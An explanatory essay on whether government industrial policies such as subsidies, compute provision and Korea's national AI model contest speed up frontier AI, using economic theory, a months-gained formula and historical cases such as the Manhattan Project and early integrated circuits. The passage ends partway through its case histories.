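# Do Government Industrial Policies Speed Up Frontier AI?

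## What industrial policy is, and what it would mean to speed up the AI frontier

Industrial policy is deliberate state action to change what an economy produces. Governments pursue it with subsidies, purchases, trade barriers, public investment and special treatment for chosen firms. In *Remaking Industrial Policy*, the economist Rodrik (2024) traces the American version back to Alexander Hamilton in 1791. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer target. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments have put public money into chips, data centres and national AI models, some hoping to lead the world and others hoping to depend less on the leaders. Such spending may help a country's firms without making the most advanced AI systems arrive any sooner, but public debate often confuses the two effects.

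### Promoting X and not Y

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024), a review of the evidence, offers a widely used definition of industrial policies as those that "explicitly target the transformation of the structure of economic activity" for some public goal, such as growth, good jobs, a cleaner climate or national security. The government chooses to promote some activities over others, usually without naming the ones it leaves out. A tax credit for chip factories therefore counts, but a tax cut for every company does not, because it hardly changes the mix of what the economy makes. Policies that support services or research can also count, as can those that involve no money, such as regular meetings where officials and firms clear obstacles for one sector.

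Governments are using industrial policy more. In *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, a study of China, the European Union and the United States, Martín Espejo (2026) counted about 1,100 selective measures a year between 2009 and 2019 and close to 1,900 a year from 2022 to 2024. These measures were increasingly concentrated in sectors that governments call strategic.

Governments already use most of these instruments for AI. A research grant pays for a project in advance. In *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) named nearly 300 projects that will apply AI to scientific research. A subsidy lowers a firm's costs. South Korea's science ministry supplies the teams in its national model competition with Nvidia B200 processors, the chips on which they train their models. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research,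 SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reported that the ministry would raise the supply from around 768 chips to about 1,000. Tax credits also lower a firm's costs, by reducing its tax bill. AI Now Institute's essay collection *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) cites the CHIPS Act, the American law that supports domestic chip factories, as the familiar example.

Under procurement, the state buys the product and so creates a market for it. AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, objects to procurement mandates that push AI tools quickly into sensitive public services. With an equity stake, the state becomes a part-owner. Korea plans to put 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of equity into a new AI project in 2027, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). A company could also give the state a stake, which would make the state an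 owner without adding to the company's research budget. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026).

Governments can pay for computers that researchers use. The American Science Cloud, funded by a $40 million award to four US national laboratories, will host AI models and scientific data for the wider research community, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Governments can also offer cheap land and power, which data centres need. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) lists land, power, cooling and buildings among the things that Korea can secure with money alone.

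Protection shields home producers from foreign rivals. Korea's competition includes a form of protection, a rule that contestants must train every component themselves. Kan and colleagues report that the government disqualified the internet company Naver for using image and audio components from the Chinese firm Alibaba. Export controls act on the rivals directly. American licensing rules, for example, restrict Chinese buyers' access to advanced AI chips. Export controls can lengthen a country's lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next country, without improving its best model.

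A government can use several of these tools to support one firm. A national champion is a domestic company that a government favours so that it can compete with foreign leaders. According to the AI Now Institute, some British technology figures regret that their government let Google buy the London laboratory DeepMind, which they see as a champion given away. Korea instead supports several teams in a competition, with judges dropping the weakest at each stage.

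### Moving the frontier, catching up, spreading

Frontier AI capability is what the most capable AI models in the world can do at a given date, whether or not their developers have released them. Let T(c) be the date on which some developer first reaches capability level c, and T₀(c) the date on which that would have happened without a given policy. The policy has sped up the frontier at level c by T₀(c) − T(c) months. It might bring every level forward by the same few months, or it might increase the rate of progress. That rate has increased before. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, the frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the earlier type.

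Catch-up means that a follower gets closer to the frontier without moving it. The usual measure is a lag. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the developer yaroslavvb (2026) computes this lag for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It is the time between the release of the first proprietary model to reach a given score and the release of an open model with that score. In June 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.2, matched the score of 51 that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag therefore measures how long the follower took to match a level the leader had already reached, not how far it still has to go. A lag can also shrink because the leader has slowed down.

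A policy can help a country catch up without speeding up the frontier. Suppose the world's best model scores 50 this year and 60 next year, and a government pays for a national model that scores 30 this year and 50 next year. The national model has halved the gap and matched the previous year's best score, but the frontier is at 60, where it would have been without the subsidy.

Korea's government, for example, launched its national model project in June 2025, aiming to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading frontier models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). A team could meet that target and still be behind the frontier. By August 2026 the ministry could say that the gap had narrowed. The best of the four competing models, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from a set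 of hard tests. That placed it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. This is a respectable catch-up result, but it is not evidence that the frontier moved.

The ministry now also plans a separate "frontier" project, but even here it uses the word loosely. Nam says the project aims for a model that can compete with leading Chinese open-source models. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average.

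Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology to more users, firms and countries. The American grants for AI in science mostly fund diffusion, since they pay researchers to use AI in their fields. Korea's older project will do the same if its focus shifts as planned towards models for particular industries. Some people equate AI leadership with diffusion. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has argued that America's position depends on AI spreading into every sector and cannot be judged by one frontier model. Kan and colleagues observe that Nvidia has a commercial reason to prefer this measure, since it would otherwise sell to a handful of giant customers.

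### The inputs of frontier AI

Five inputs go into a frontier model. The most visible is compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters over vast quantities of text and other material, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. Research ideas determine how much capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a recent example. Epoch AI notes that the frontier began advancing faster in 2024, at roughly the same time as these models rose. Skilled people come up with the ideas and run the training. Models learn from data, and electricity runs the chips.

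Public money secures some of these inputs much more easily than others. Korea's programme subsidised compute, data and researchers, yet when the government offered each team funds to recruit from abroad, only the startup Upstage accepted. Chips are even harder to secure. Kan and colleagues consider capital the easier half of Korea's problem, because the country has no maker of leading AI chips and spending more would not guarantee it the newest foreign ones.

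It also matters who receives the input. Giving a follower more compute shortens its lag behind the leaders. To speed up the frontier, a policy has to relieve a shortage at a leading developer, help another developer overtake the leaders, or produce an idea that the leaders use.

### What public money adds

Suppose a firm plans to spend 100 of its own money on a model and the state gives it 100 more. If the firm keeps to its plan, total spending is 200 and all the public money pays for new work. If the firm cuts its own spending to 40, the total is 140, so 40 of the public money pays for new work and the other 60 replaces private money. Additionality is the share of public money that pays for work that would not otherwise have been done, which is 40% in this case. Economists call such a fall in private spending crowding out. Crowding in happens when public spending causes private spending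 on the same thing to rise, say from 100 to 130.

Many programmes try to force crowding in. Korea's new project, for example, requires participating companies to match the state's investment with private funds. But a matching rule is weak evidence of additionality, because a company that had already budgeted for a large model can offer that budget as its match. The AI Now Institute also warns that governments often attract private capital by taking on most of the risk themselves.

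Some of the benefit also goes to firms or countries other than the one that paid, which is called a spillover. Korea's contestants must publish their models openly, so developers anywhere can learn from work that Korean taxpayers funded. Spillovers are a classic argument for public support, because private firms neglect benefits they cannot sell. They also mean that a subsidy may have its main effect in another country, where an evaluator of the programme is unlikely to look.

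### Why the effect is hard to see

Nobody can observe T₀(c), the date without the policy. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind the index, attributed the growth of Korean AI to domestic talent, public investment and the incentives of the state project, according to the news service Edaily. That may be right, but three of the original contestants, LG, SK Telecom and Naver, had trained language models before ChatGPT existed. *Exaone 4.0 Just Six Months Behind GPT-5*, in the Asia Business Daily, reported that a Microsoft index put LG's model about six months behind the frontier in the autumn of 2025. LG had released that model in July, a month before the government picked its teams. Any estimate of the programme's effect therefore depends on a guess about how far LG would have got alone.

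Comparing sectors that received help with sectors that did not is no remedy, because governments do not choose at random. Juhász and colleagues show this with a small model. Let a sector's performance be

g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s).

Here A is what the sector would achieve if markets worked perfectly, θ (between 0 and 1) is the share lost to market failure, and s is the subsidy, which repairs some of that loss. The last term is the cost of intervening, where α(s) grows faster and faster as the subsidy increases and φ is larger for a less capable government. Suppose, for illustration, that A = 10, φ = 10 and α(s) = s²/2. The best subsidy then equals θ. A sector with θ = 0.2 gets a subsidy of 0.2 and performs at 8.2, up from 8.0 without it. A sector with θ = 0.6 gets 0.6 and performs at 5.8, up from 4.0. The larger subsidy raised performance by 1.8 and the smaller one by only 0.2, yet an analyst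 who sees only subsidies and performance finds that the heavily subsidised sector does worse. A government that handed money to its friends would produce the same pattern, so the review calls public-spirited and self-serving governments "observationally equivalent".

In AI, the bias is more likely to be in the opposite direction, because governments are backing a sector that is already growing. The AI Now Institute recounts that AI was one of several industries in the public case for the CHIPS Act until chip demand surged after ChatGPT and gave the effort new momentum. The frontier sped up in 2024, so any government programme launched a few months earlier would seem to have worked, even if it contributed nothing.

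Patents are easy to count but are a poor guide to the frontier. The Korea Times (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that Korea led the world in AI patents per person, with 14.31 per 100,000 people against 4.68 in the United States. In the same year, Korea produced 5 notable AI models and the United States 50. A patent does not show how well an invention works, firms in different countries file for different reasons, and a developer may prefer to keep a valuable training method secret. Measures of output, such as sales or factories built, are closer to what industrial policy aims at, but they can rise through catch-up alone. Juhász and colleagues add that a subsidy can raise investment in steel when the market failure was in pharmaceuticals, so that the policy works as intended and still wastes money.

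Benchmark scores are the most direct evidence of capability, but they give different estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's general index. In cyber capabilities the gap is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

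Korea's judges met the same difficulty. Motif's model led the second round on the Artificial Analysis index with 47 points, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that it nevertheless came last overall and was eliminated. Expert reviews and user tests accounted for 60 of the 100 points, and the ministry found Motif weaker on practical use. The decision looks strange as a judgement of capability but is easier to defend as a way to choose a supplier for Korean industry, although Kan and colleagues point out that the user tests were not blind and may have favoured famous names.

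### Two ways to look for cause

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group covered by a policy with the change in a group that was not. Suppose subsidised firms raise their output from 10 to 18 while similar unsubsidised firms go from 12 to 17. The first group gained 8 and the second 5, so the estimated effect of the subsidy is 3. The subtraction removes anything that raised output equally in both groups, such as a boom in demand. The method assumes that both groups would have grown by the same amount without the subsidy, which is false when officials pick firms that were already about to grow faster. Spillovers can also distort the estimate. If the unsubsidised firms grow by learning from the subsidised ones, the method underestimates the subsidy's effect.

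The method of instrumental variables relies on an outside factor that changes who receives support but affects the result only through that support. Juhász and colleagues mention a study of British regions whose right to grant subsidies depended on criteria set in Brussels. If a change in the criteria brings some areas 4 million pounds more in subsidy, and those areas end up with 20 more jobs than they otherwise would have, dividing 20 by 4 gives an estimate of 5 jobs per million pounds. The estimate is wrong if the criteria affected jobs in some other way, for instance because they singled out regions that were due to recover anyway.

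A clean result of this kind is still open to dispute, because it shows what happens when support arrives more or less by accident. Juhász and colleagues describe how sceptics can dismiss it by arguing that real subsidies follow lobbying, and supporters by arguing that they follow careful analysis.

Frontier AI poses a more basic problem for both methods, which need many firms, regions or countries, some with the policy and some without. The world has only one AI frontier, so there is no second one without the policy to compare it with. The methods can measure what a policy did for its recipients, but researchers need further argument to infer any effect on the frontier from that.

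## What economic theory and a simple calculation predict

Although there is only one AI frontier to observe, economists can still work out when public money should help, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of how many months sooner AI could advance with it.

### Reasons for a government to step in

Knowledge is hard to keep private. Suppose a developer could discover a training method worth $10 million to itself and another $15 million to the competitors who would copy it. The developer will spend at most $10 million on the search, although the method is worth $25 million in total. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines a firm's research and development (R&D) wedge as the social return on one more unit of research minus the private return. In this example the wedge is $15 million, and a subsidy could close it.

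The wedge can also be negative. If a developer spends heavily to win customers from a rival whose model is almost as good, it may earn a lot while users gain little. Leading AI companies make discoveries that others copy, but they also compete for the same customers, so spillovers alone do not prove that they spend too little.

The spillover argument is strongest for basic research, which rarely leads to a product that its discoverer can sell. But a general research subsidy may not reach it. *Basically Trapped* (2025) models why free markets supply too little basic research. In that model, subsidizing every type of research at the same rate benefits firms that are already good at applied work. A government that wants new ideas would have to subsidize basic research specifically.

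Risky projects may also lack finance. Lenders find it hard to judge an unproven research plan, and a failed training run leaves them little to repossess. This argument fits startups better than technology giants, which can pay out of their profits. Even so, Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. These companies can still borrow, so public money would make the most difference to a capable developer that cannot.

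Finally, some investments pay off only if other firms invest at the same time. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu 2026), a study of the AI supply chain, gives the example of refineries for the minerals that go into chips. Nobody will build one without assured raw material and buyers, and a dominant producer can cut its prices until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium, a metal used in chips, when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Chinese refiners have also had two decades to lower their costs through practice. A government can solve this problem by promising to buy the output or guaranteeing a minimum price. This would protect chip makers if China cut off supplies, but it would not speed up the next frontier model, because gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost.

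### Why the money may achieve less

Officials have to choose whom to support, and the projects most likely to succeed are often those that firms would have funded anyway. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, argues that a government would need to reward programme managers for picking socially useful proposals and penalise them for funding work that firms would do without help, and that such a system would be difficult to run. The temptation to fund safe projects is strong in AI, because a minister who backs an established developer can expect it to produce a good model. The developer may then cut its own budget, which is the crowding out described earlier.

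Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found a form of crowding out that occurs even when every recipient spends the money as promised. Most R&D spending pays salaries, and the number of scientists changes little when pay rises. Using American survey data on wages, he showed that government research spending pushed up scientists' pay, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Part of the money therefore bought the same research at a higher price. He concluded that the usual estimates of R&D policy's effects may be 30 to 50% too high. At the upper figure, a programme credited with 150 units of extra research produced only 100. Firms that received no federal money also had to pay their scientists more, which reduced the research they did.

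Later evidence is more favorable to public funding. A study quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump* found that 10% more government-funded R&D led to 4.3% more private R&D, apparently through extra staff as well as higher pay.

The size of Goolsbee's effect depends on the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity on offer rises when the price rises by 1%. If public money raises total spending on an input by 10%, its price rises by roughly 10/(1 + e)% and its quantity by 10e/(1 + e)%. With e = 4, the quantity grows by 8%. With e = 0.5, it grows by only 3.3%, and the price rises by 6.7%. With e = 0, supply is fixed and the whole subsidy goes to whoever sells the input.

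One answer is to subsidise the supply of scientists and engineers instead of the demand for them, an option Romer (2001) considered in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*. But it takes years to produce an experienced researcher, and few people anywhere have carried out a very large training run. Only one team took up Korea's offer of recruitment money, which suggests that cash can do little here in the short term.

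### Chips, packaging and memory

Hardware may be scarcer still. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins them closely enough to exchange data quickly. Akimitsu measures market concentration at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

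In July 2026, the use of frontier models scored about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply, scored 4,174. Advanced packaging scored 8,100 because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC holds about 90% of the market. The machines that print the finest circuits score close to 10,000 because the Dutch company ASML makes all of them.

A high score means that there are few sellers, but those sellers may still be able to expand. Who buys their output gives some evidence of whether they can. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. AI companies with more money can therefore outbid phone and computer makers for logic dies, but they cannot do the same for packaging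 and memory because hardly any other buyers are left to outbid.

The main bottleneck can also change. Epoch AI reports that packaging was the main one in late 2024 and early 2025. It also reports that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Some of memory's rise may reflect chips that carry more memory rather than a shortage. But a chip needs every part, so a subsidy that eases one shortage may leave production limited by another.

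Suppose packaging capacity limits this year's supply to 100 chips and developers have $100 to spend on them, so each chip costs $1. A government then gives $10 to a developer that already had $20. Total spending rises to $110 and the price to $1.10. The favoured developer gets about 27 chips instead of 20, and the others get about 73 instead of 80. The total number of chips is unchanged, and the chip makers earn an extra $10. If the favoured developer was the leader, the frontier may still advance faster because the leader has more compute. If it was a follower, it catches up faster, but the leader has fewer chips and the frontier may slow down.

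Higher prices encourage suppliers to expand, but slowly. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, compared with under two in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years, according to Akimitsu. Data centres go up much faster. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) notes that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months. So within a year or two, public money can mostly change who gets the chips and power that already exist or are on the way.

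### Who keeps an AI subsidy

Developers with few competitors can also raise their prices in response to a subsidy meant for their customers. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze a market in which a developer sells access to its model to a deployer, which adapts the model for users. The developer sets a fee and decides how open to be. A more open model is easier to adapt, but it also lets the deployer switch to a rival more easily later. The deployer learns from experience, which ties it to the model it already uses. The paper then adds a government subsidy that covers part of the fee for each use.

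The outcome depends on how strong this learning is. At one level, the subsidy persuades the developer to open its model fully and take the extra income now, even though the deployer will later leave for the rival. Both developers, the deployer and consumers all gain, before counting the cost to taxpayers. At a higher level of learning, the developer would charge a low fee without the subsidy to build a lasting relationship, but the subsidy makes a high fee more attractive. In Xu and colleagues' illustrative example, a subsidy of 0.5 raises the fee from 0.8 to 2.5. The deployer pays 2.0 after the subsidy, 2.5 times what it paid without one. The developer also becomes less open, so the deployer adapts the model less and total welfare falls. Xu and colleagues prove this only for small subsidies and a limited range of conditions.

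*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies a subsidy that instead covers a share of the model provider's computing costs. In the model, two competing firms pay the provider to fine-tune its model on their data, then pay again each time their customers use it. The subsidy lowers the price of fine-tuning, so both firms fine-tune more and their products improve. Consumers and the provider always gain. The two firms can lose when compute is expensive, because they spend more on preparing data and the provider charges more for use. Consumers gain more than the subsidy costs only if compute and data preparation are fairly cheap and the subsidy rate is not too high.

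In both economic models, some of the benefit can go to the AI developer, but neither model covers what the developer does with the money. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying AI model fixed. If the developer spends its extra profit on a larger training run, a subsidy for users could indirectly advance frontier AI. If it pays the profit out to shareholders, the subsidy has at most spread existing technology.

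### A formula for months gained

Suppose compute at the frontier grows by a factor G each year. Public money pays for an additional share g, and a is the additionality, here the share of the public compute that nobody would otherwise have had. Frontier compute is then 1 + a·g times as large as it would have been. Without the policy, it would have taken ln(1 + a·g)/ln(G) years to grow by that much, so each capability level arrives earlier by

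months gained = 12 × ln(1 + a·g) / ln(G).

For G, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If governments add 10% to compute and none of it replaces private compute, the gain is 12 × ln(1.1)/ln(2.5), or about 1.2 months. If half of it does, the gain is about 0.6 months. Doubling the world's frontier compute without replacing any private compute would gain about nine months.

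Goolsbee's effect lowers a. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, only a third of the money buys extra chips, so a 10% addition gains about 0.4 months even if no company cuts its own budget. If public money attracts private money, a can exceed 1. At a = 1.3, the same 10% addition gains 1.6 months.

The result also depends on which growth rate is right. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The faster compute grows anyway, the less time a given addition to it saves.

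| Growth in compute per year | 10% added, half of it additional | 10% added, all additional | Compute doubled, all additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (chip sales) | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 9.1 months |
| 3.3-fold (total capacity) | 0.5 months | 1.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 5-fold (training runs) | 0.4 months | 0.7 months | 5.2 months |

The formula assumes that the government keeps adding the same percentage as total compute grows. A single purchase equal to 10% of compute this year is only 4% of next year's total, and the gain falls from 1.2 months to about 0.5. Maintaining the 10% would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and finds that the company's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Adding 10% to Anthropic's compute would cost about $4 billion a year at the current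 rate, and about $16 billion the following year if that growth continued.

New factories face the same problem. Suppose a government decides today to build a factory that would add 10% to current chip output, and it opens in four and a half years. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the number of chips in the leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year. If chip output grew as fast, the factory would add only about 1.2% when it opened, which would move progress in compute forward by less than a week. A policy that raised the growth rate itself would help much more. If compute grew 2.75-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, it would reach a level otherwise three years away more than three months sooner, and the gain would keep growing.

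The formula also assumes that capability follows compute, but developers can advance by finding better ideas too. Suppose new ideas double what developers can get from each chip every year. Effective compute then grows fivefold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and adding 10% to the chips gains only 0.7 months. This weakens the case for chip subsidies. Research grants look better, because an idea that makes everyone's training 20% more efficient gains as much time as 20% more compute, about 1.4 months at the same fivefold growth, and may cost very little. The gain lasts only until someone else would have had the idea. The formula also leaves out that more compute can speed up research, since developers need chips to run experiments.

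Leaks across borders affect a country's lead more than they affect when the frontier advances. A country that gains 1.2 months may lose part of that lead as rivals copy its methods or its own companies publish their models, but the world still reaches the new level earlier. A subsidy to a follower can even advance the frontier, if the follower publishes an idea that the leaders adopt.

### How much compute governments have

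The share g is small partly because private companies now own most AI hardware. Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers, which they define as systems with at least 1% of the leading machine's performance when they start operating. Companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The leading machine was Summit, at a US national laboratory, in 2019 and Colossus, a private system, by March 2025. The performance of leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for leading company machines. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative.

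Newer figures suggest that ownership has become more concentrated since. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This measure differs from the earlier one, and some of the remaining 29% belongs to other companies.

If governments owned 20% of the world's AI compute, doubled it and shared the new machines among all developers in proportion to what they already had, the formula gives a gain of about 2.4 months. The gain would be much larger if one leading developer got all the new machines. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's stock in January 2026 at over 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip. A fifth of that is 3 million, while OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025,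 according to Epoch AI. The new machines would almost triple OpenAI's compute, which has been growing about fourfold a year, so OpenAI would gain about nine months. Governments could therefore speed up frontier AI more by concentrating compute in one developer than by adding to the total.

### An "AI Manhattan Project" as an upper bound

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considered an extreme case of this idea, in which the US government pools private AI resources and spends as large a share of national income as the programmes that built the atomic bomb or landed people on the moon. The Apollo programme peaked at 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to about $244 billion a year today. Three years of such spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations of training. Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's chip sales in the United States,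 which gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho estimate that the project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. It would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, which they think planned gas plants and emergency government powers could supply. Pooling existing compute alone would gain about a year, because the largest project would have four to five times as much compute. The formula gives a similar result. With training runs growing fivefold a year, a four- to fivefold increase gains 10 to 12 months.

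Two years is best read as an upper bound, because Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support and leave out the rise in chip prices that so much new demand would cause. They also note that a government might launch such a project during a war over Taiwan, which could cut off its chips. Developers usually run a series of smaller tests before a very large training run, and money cannot shorten those tests much. If training compute grows fourfold each year, a two-year gain means training a model with 16 times as much compute as the leader would otherwise have used.

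The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, though developers may have trained newer models with more. The imagined run would be 400 times larger. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, ordinary private runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029, so the project would gain little more than a year.

Chip supply looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2025. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 90 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and the project would need 27 million, less than a third of that. But by then companies will be using most of those chips to serve customers and run their own experiments. A government that took over chips from companies would delay some of that research, and Berg and Ho do not subtract the delay from their estimate of two years.

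## Case histories of state programmes, from the atomic bomb to the Fifth Generation computer

Berg and Ho base the budget in their upper bound on the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. People who think governments can speed up a technology usually cite these two programmes. Sceptics cite a run of computer projects from the 1960s to the 1980s that spent public money and still trailed American companies. The cases are easier to compare by asking what each government wanted, what it spent, and what private firms were already doing.

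### Programmes that probably brought a technology forward

The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval that January and final approval in December, and the army tested a bomb in July 1945. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion (about $22 billion in 2008 dollars), against an early estimate of $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

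No company was trying to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the chemical company DuPont to make the plutonium, but DuPont estimated that it had a low chance of producing it by 1945. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014) recounts that DuPont agreed only after a call from Roosevelt. The company insisted on a one-dollar fee because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War.

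Groves committed money to plants before the engineering existed. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, describes scientists designing plutonium reactors with technology they did not yet understand well in the laboratory. Chemists had to scale up their method of extracting plutonium about a billionfold. Groves told the scientists that time was worth more than money and that they should pursue several designs if none stood out. He also paid for several ways of concentrating the form of uranium needed for a bomb. One method forced uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, and the contractor had built a third of the $512 million plant before anyone had a suitable barrier. When this plant and its electromagnetic rival both ran into trouble in 1944, Groves added another, based on a navy method he had barely followed until then. Nobody can say when the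 bomb would have arrived without the project, but only a government wanted one, so the project probably brought it forward by years.

Engineers at two private firms, Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor, produced the first integrated circuits in 1958 and 1959, before the government bought any. An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon. The armed services were funding their own research on miniature electronics, but none of it led to the design that succeeded. The early chips were slow and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced. The Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers* explains that the chips' small size and low power use justified the price almost only in military and space equipment.

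In 1962 NASA announced that the Apollo guidance computer would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes a study by Slomovic that credits these two decisions with moving the chips into large-scale production. The Apollo computer used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, only $4 to $6 million in total. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest buyer. American chip shipments, in millions of dollars, grew as follows (the federal figures up to 1964 are estimates).

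| Year | All integrated circuits | Bought by the federal government | Federal share | Bought by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

FedTech also repeats a claim that NASA alone was buying 60% of American output by the mid-1960s, which looks too high, at least by value. Fairchild shipped about 100,000 devices for Apollo in 1964, which would have cost $2 to $3 million out of shipments of $41 million, and the Air Force was buying heavily too.

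Federal purchases kept rising after 1965, but other customers' purchases rose much faster. High early prices gave manufacturers a reason to enter the business, and they learned to make chips cheaply by filling large orders. The government also liked having a second supplier for each device, which spread know-how between firms. Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild's chip business, estimated in 1964 that an initial $2 million of government research money had grown into about $100 million of research spending, much of it by companies. If he was right, government money crowded in a large amount of private research spending, though he had an interest in praising his main customer.

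Sceptics reply that companies made the inventions and that commercial computers would eventually have needed the chips, so the orders at best created the industry a few years early. This view has some support, since a General Electric manager reported in 1964 that most of the industry expected commercial computers with integrated circuits by the end of 1965. But those expectations were based on falling prices, and military orders had contributed to the fall. A few years is also a large effect when the question is how soon a technology arrives.

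Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, also relied on large orders. The government announced it on 15 May 2020 and aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an assessment by GAO, Congress's audit office. Taylor and Stewart of Reuters later put the total above $30 billion. The first vaccinations outside trials took place on 14 December 2020, after a shorter development period than for any earlier vaccine. Production was slower than planned. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March.

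Companies had a head start here as well, since the first clinical trials began in March 2020. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, who made one of the first two authorised vaccines, joined the programme only by selling it doses, according to a separate Congressional Research Service brief. Akarinohon's *Operation Warp Speed*, an encyclopaedia entry, gives the advance order for their vaccine as $2 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he declined development money to spare his scientists the bureaucracy.

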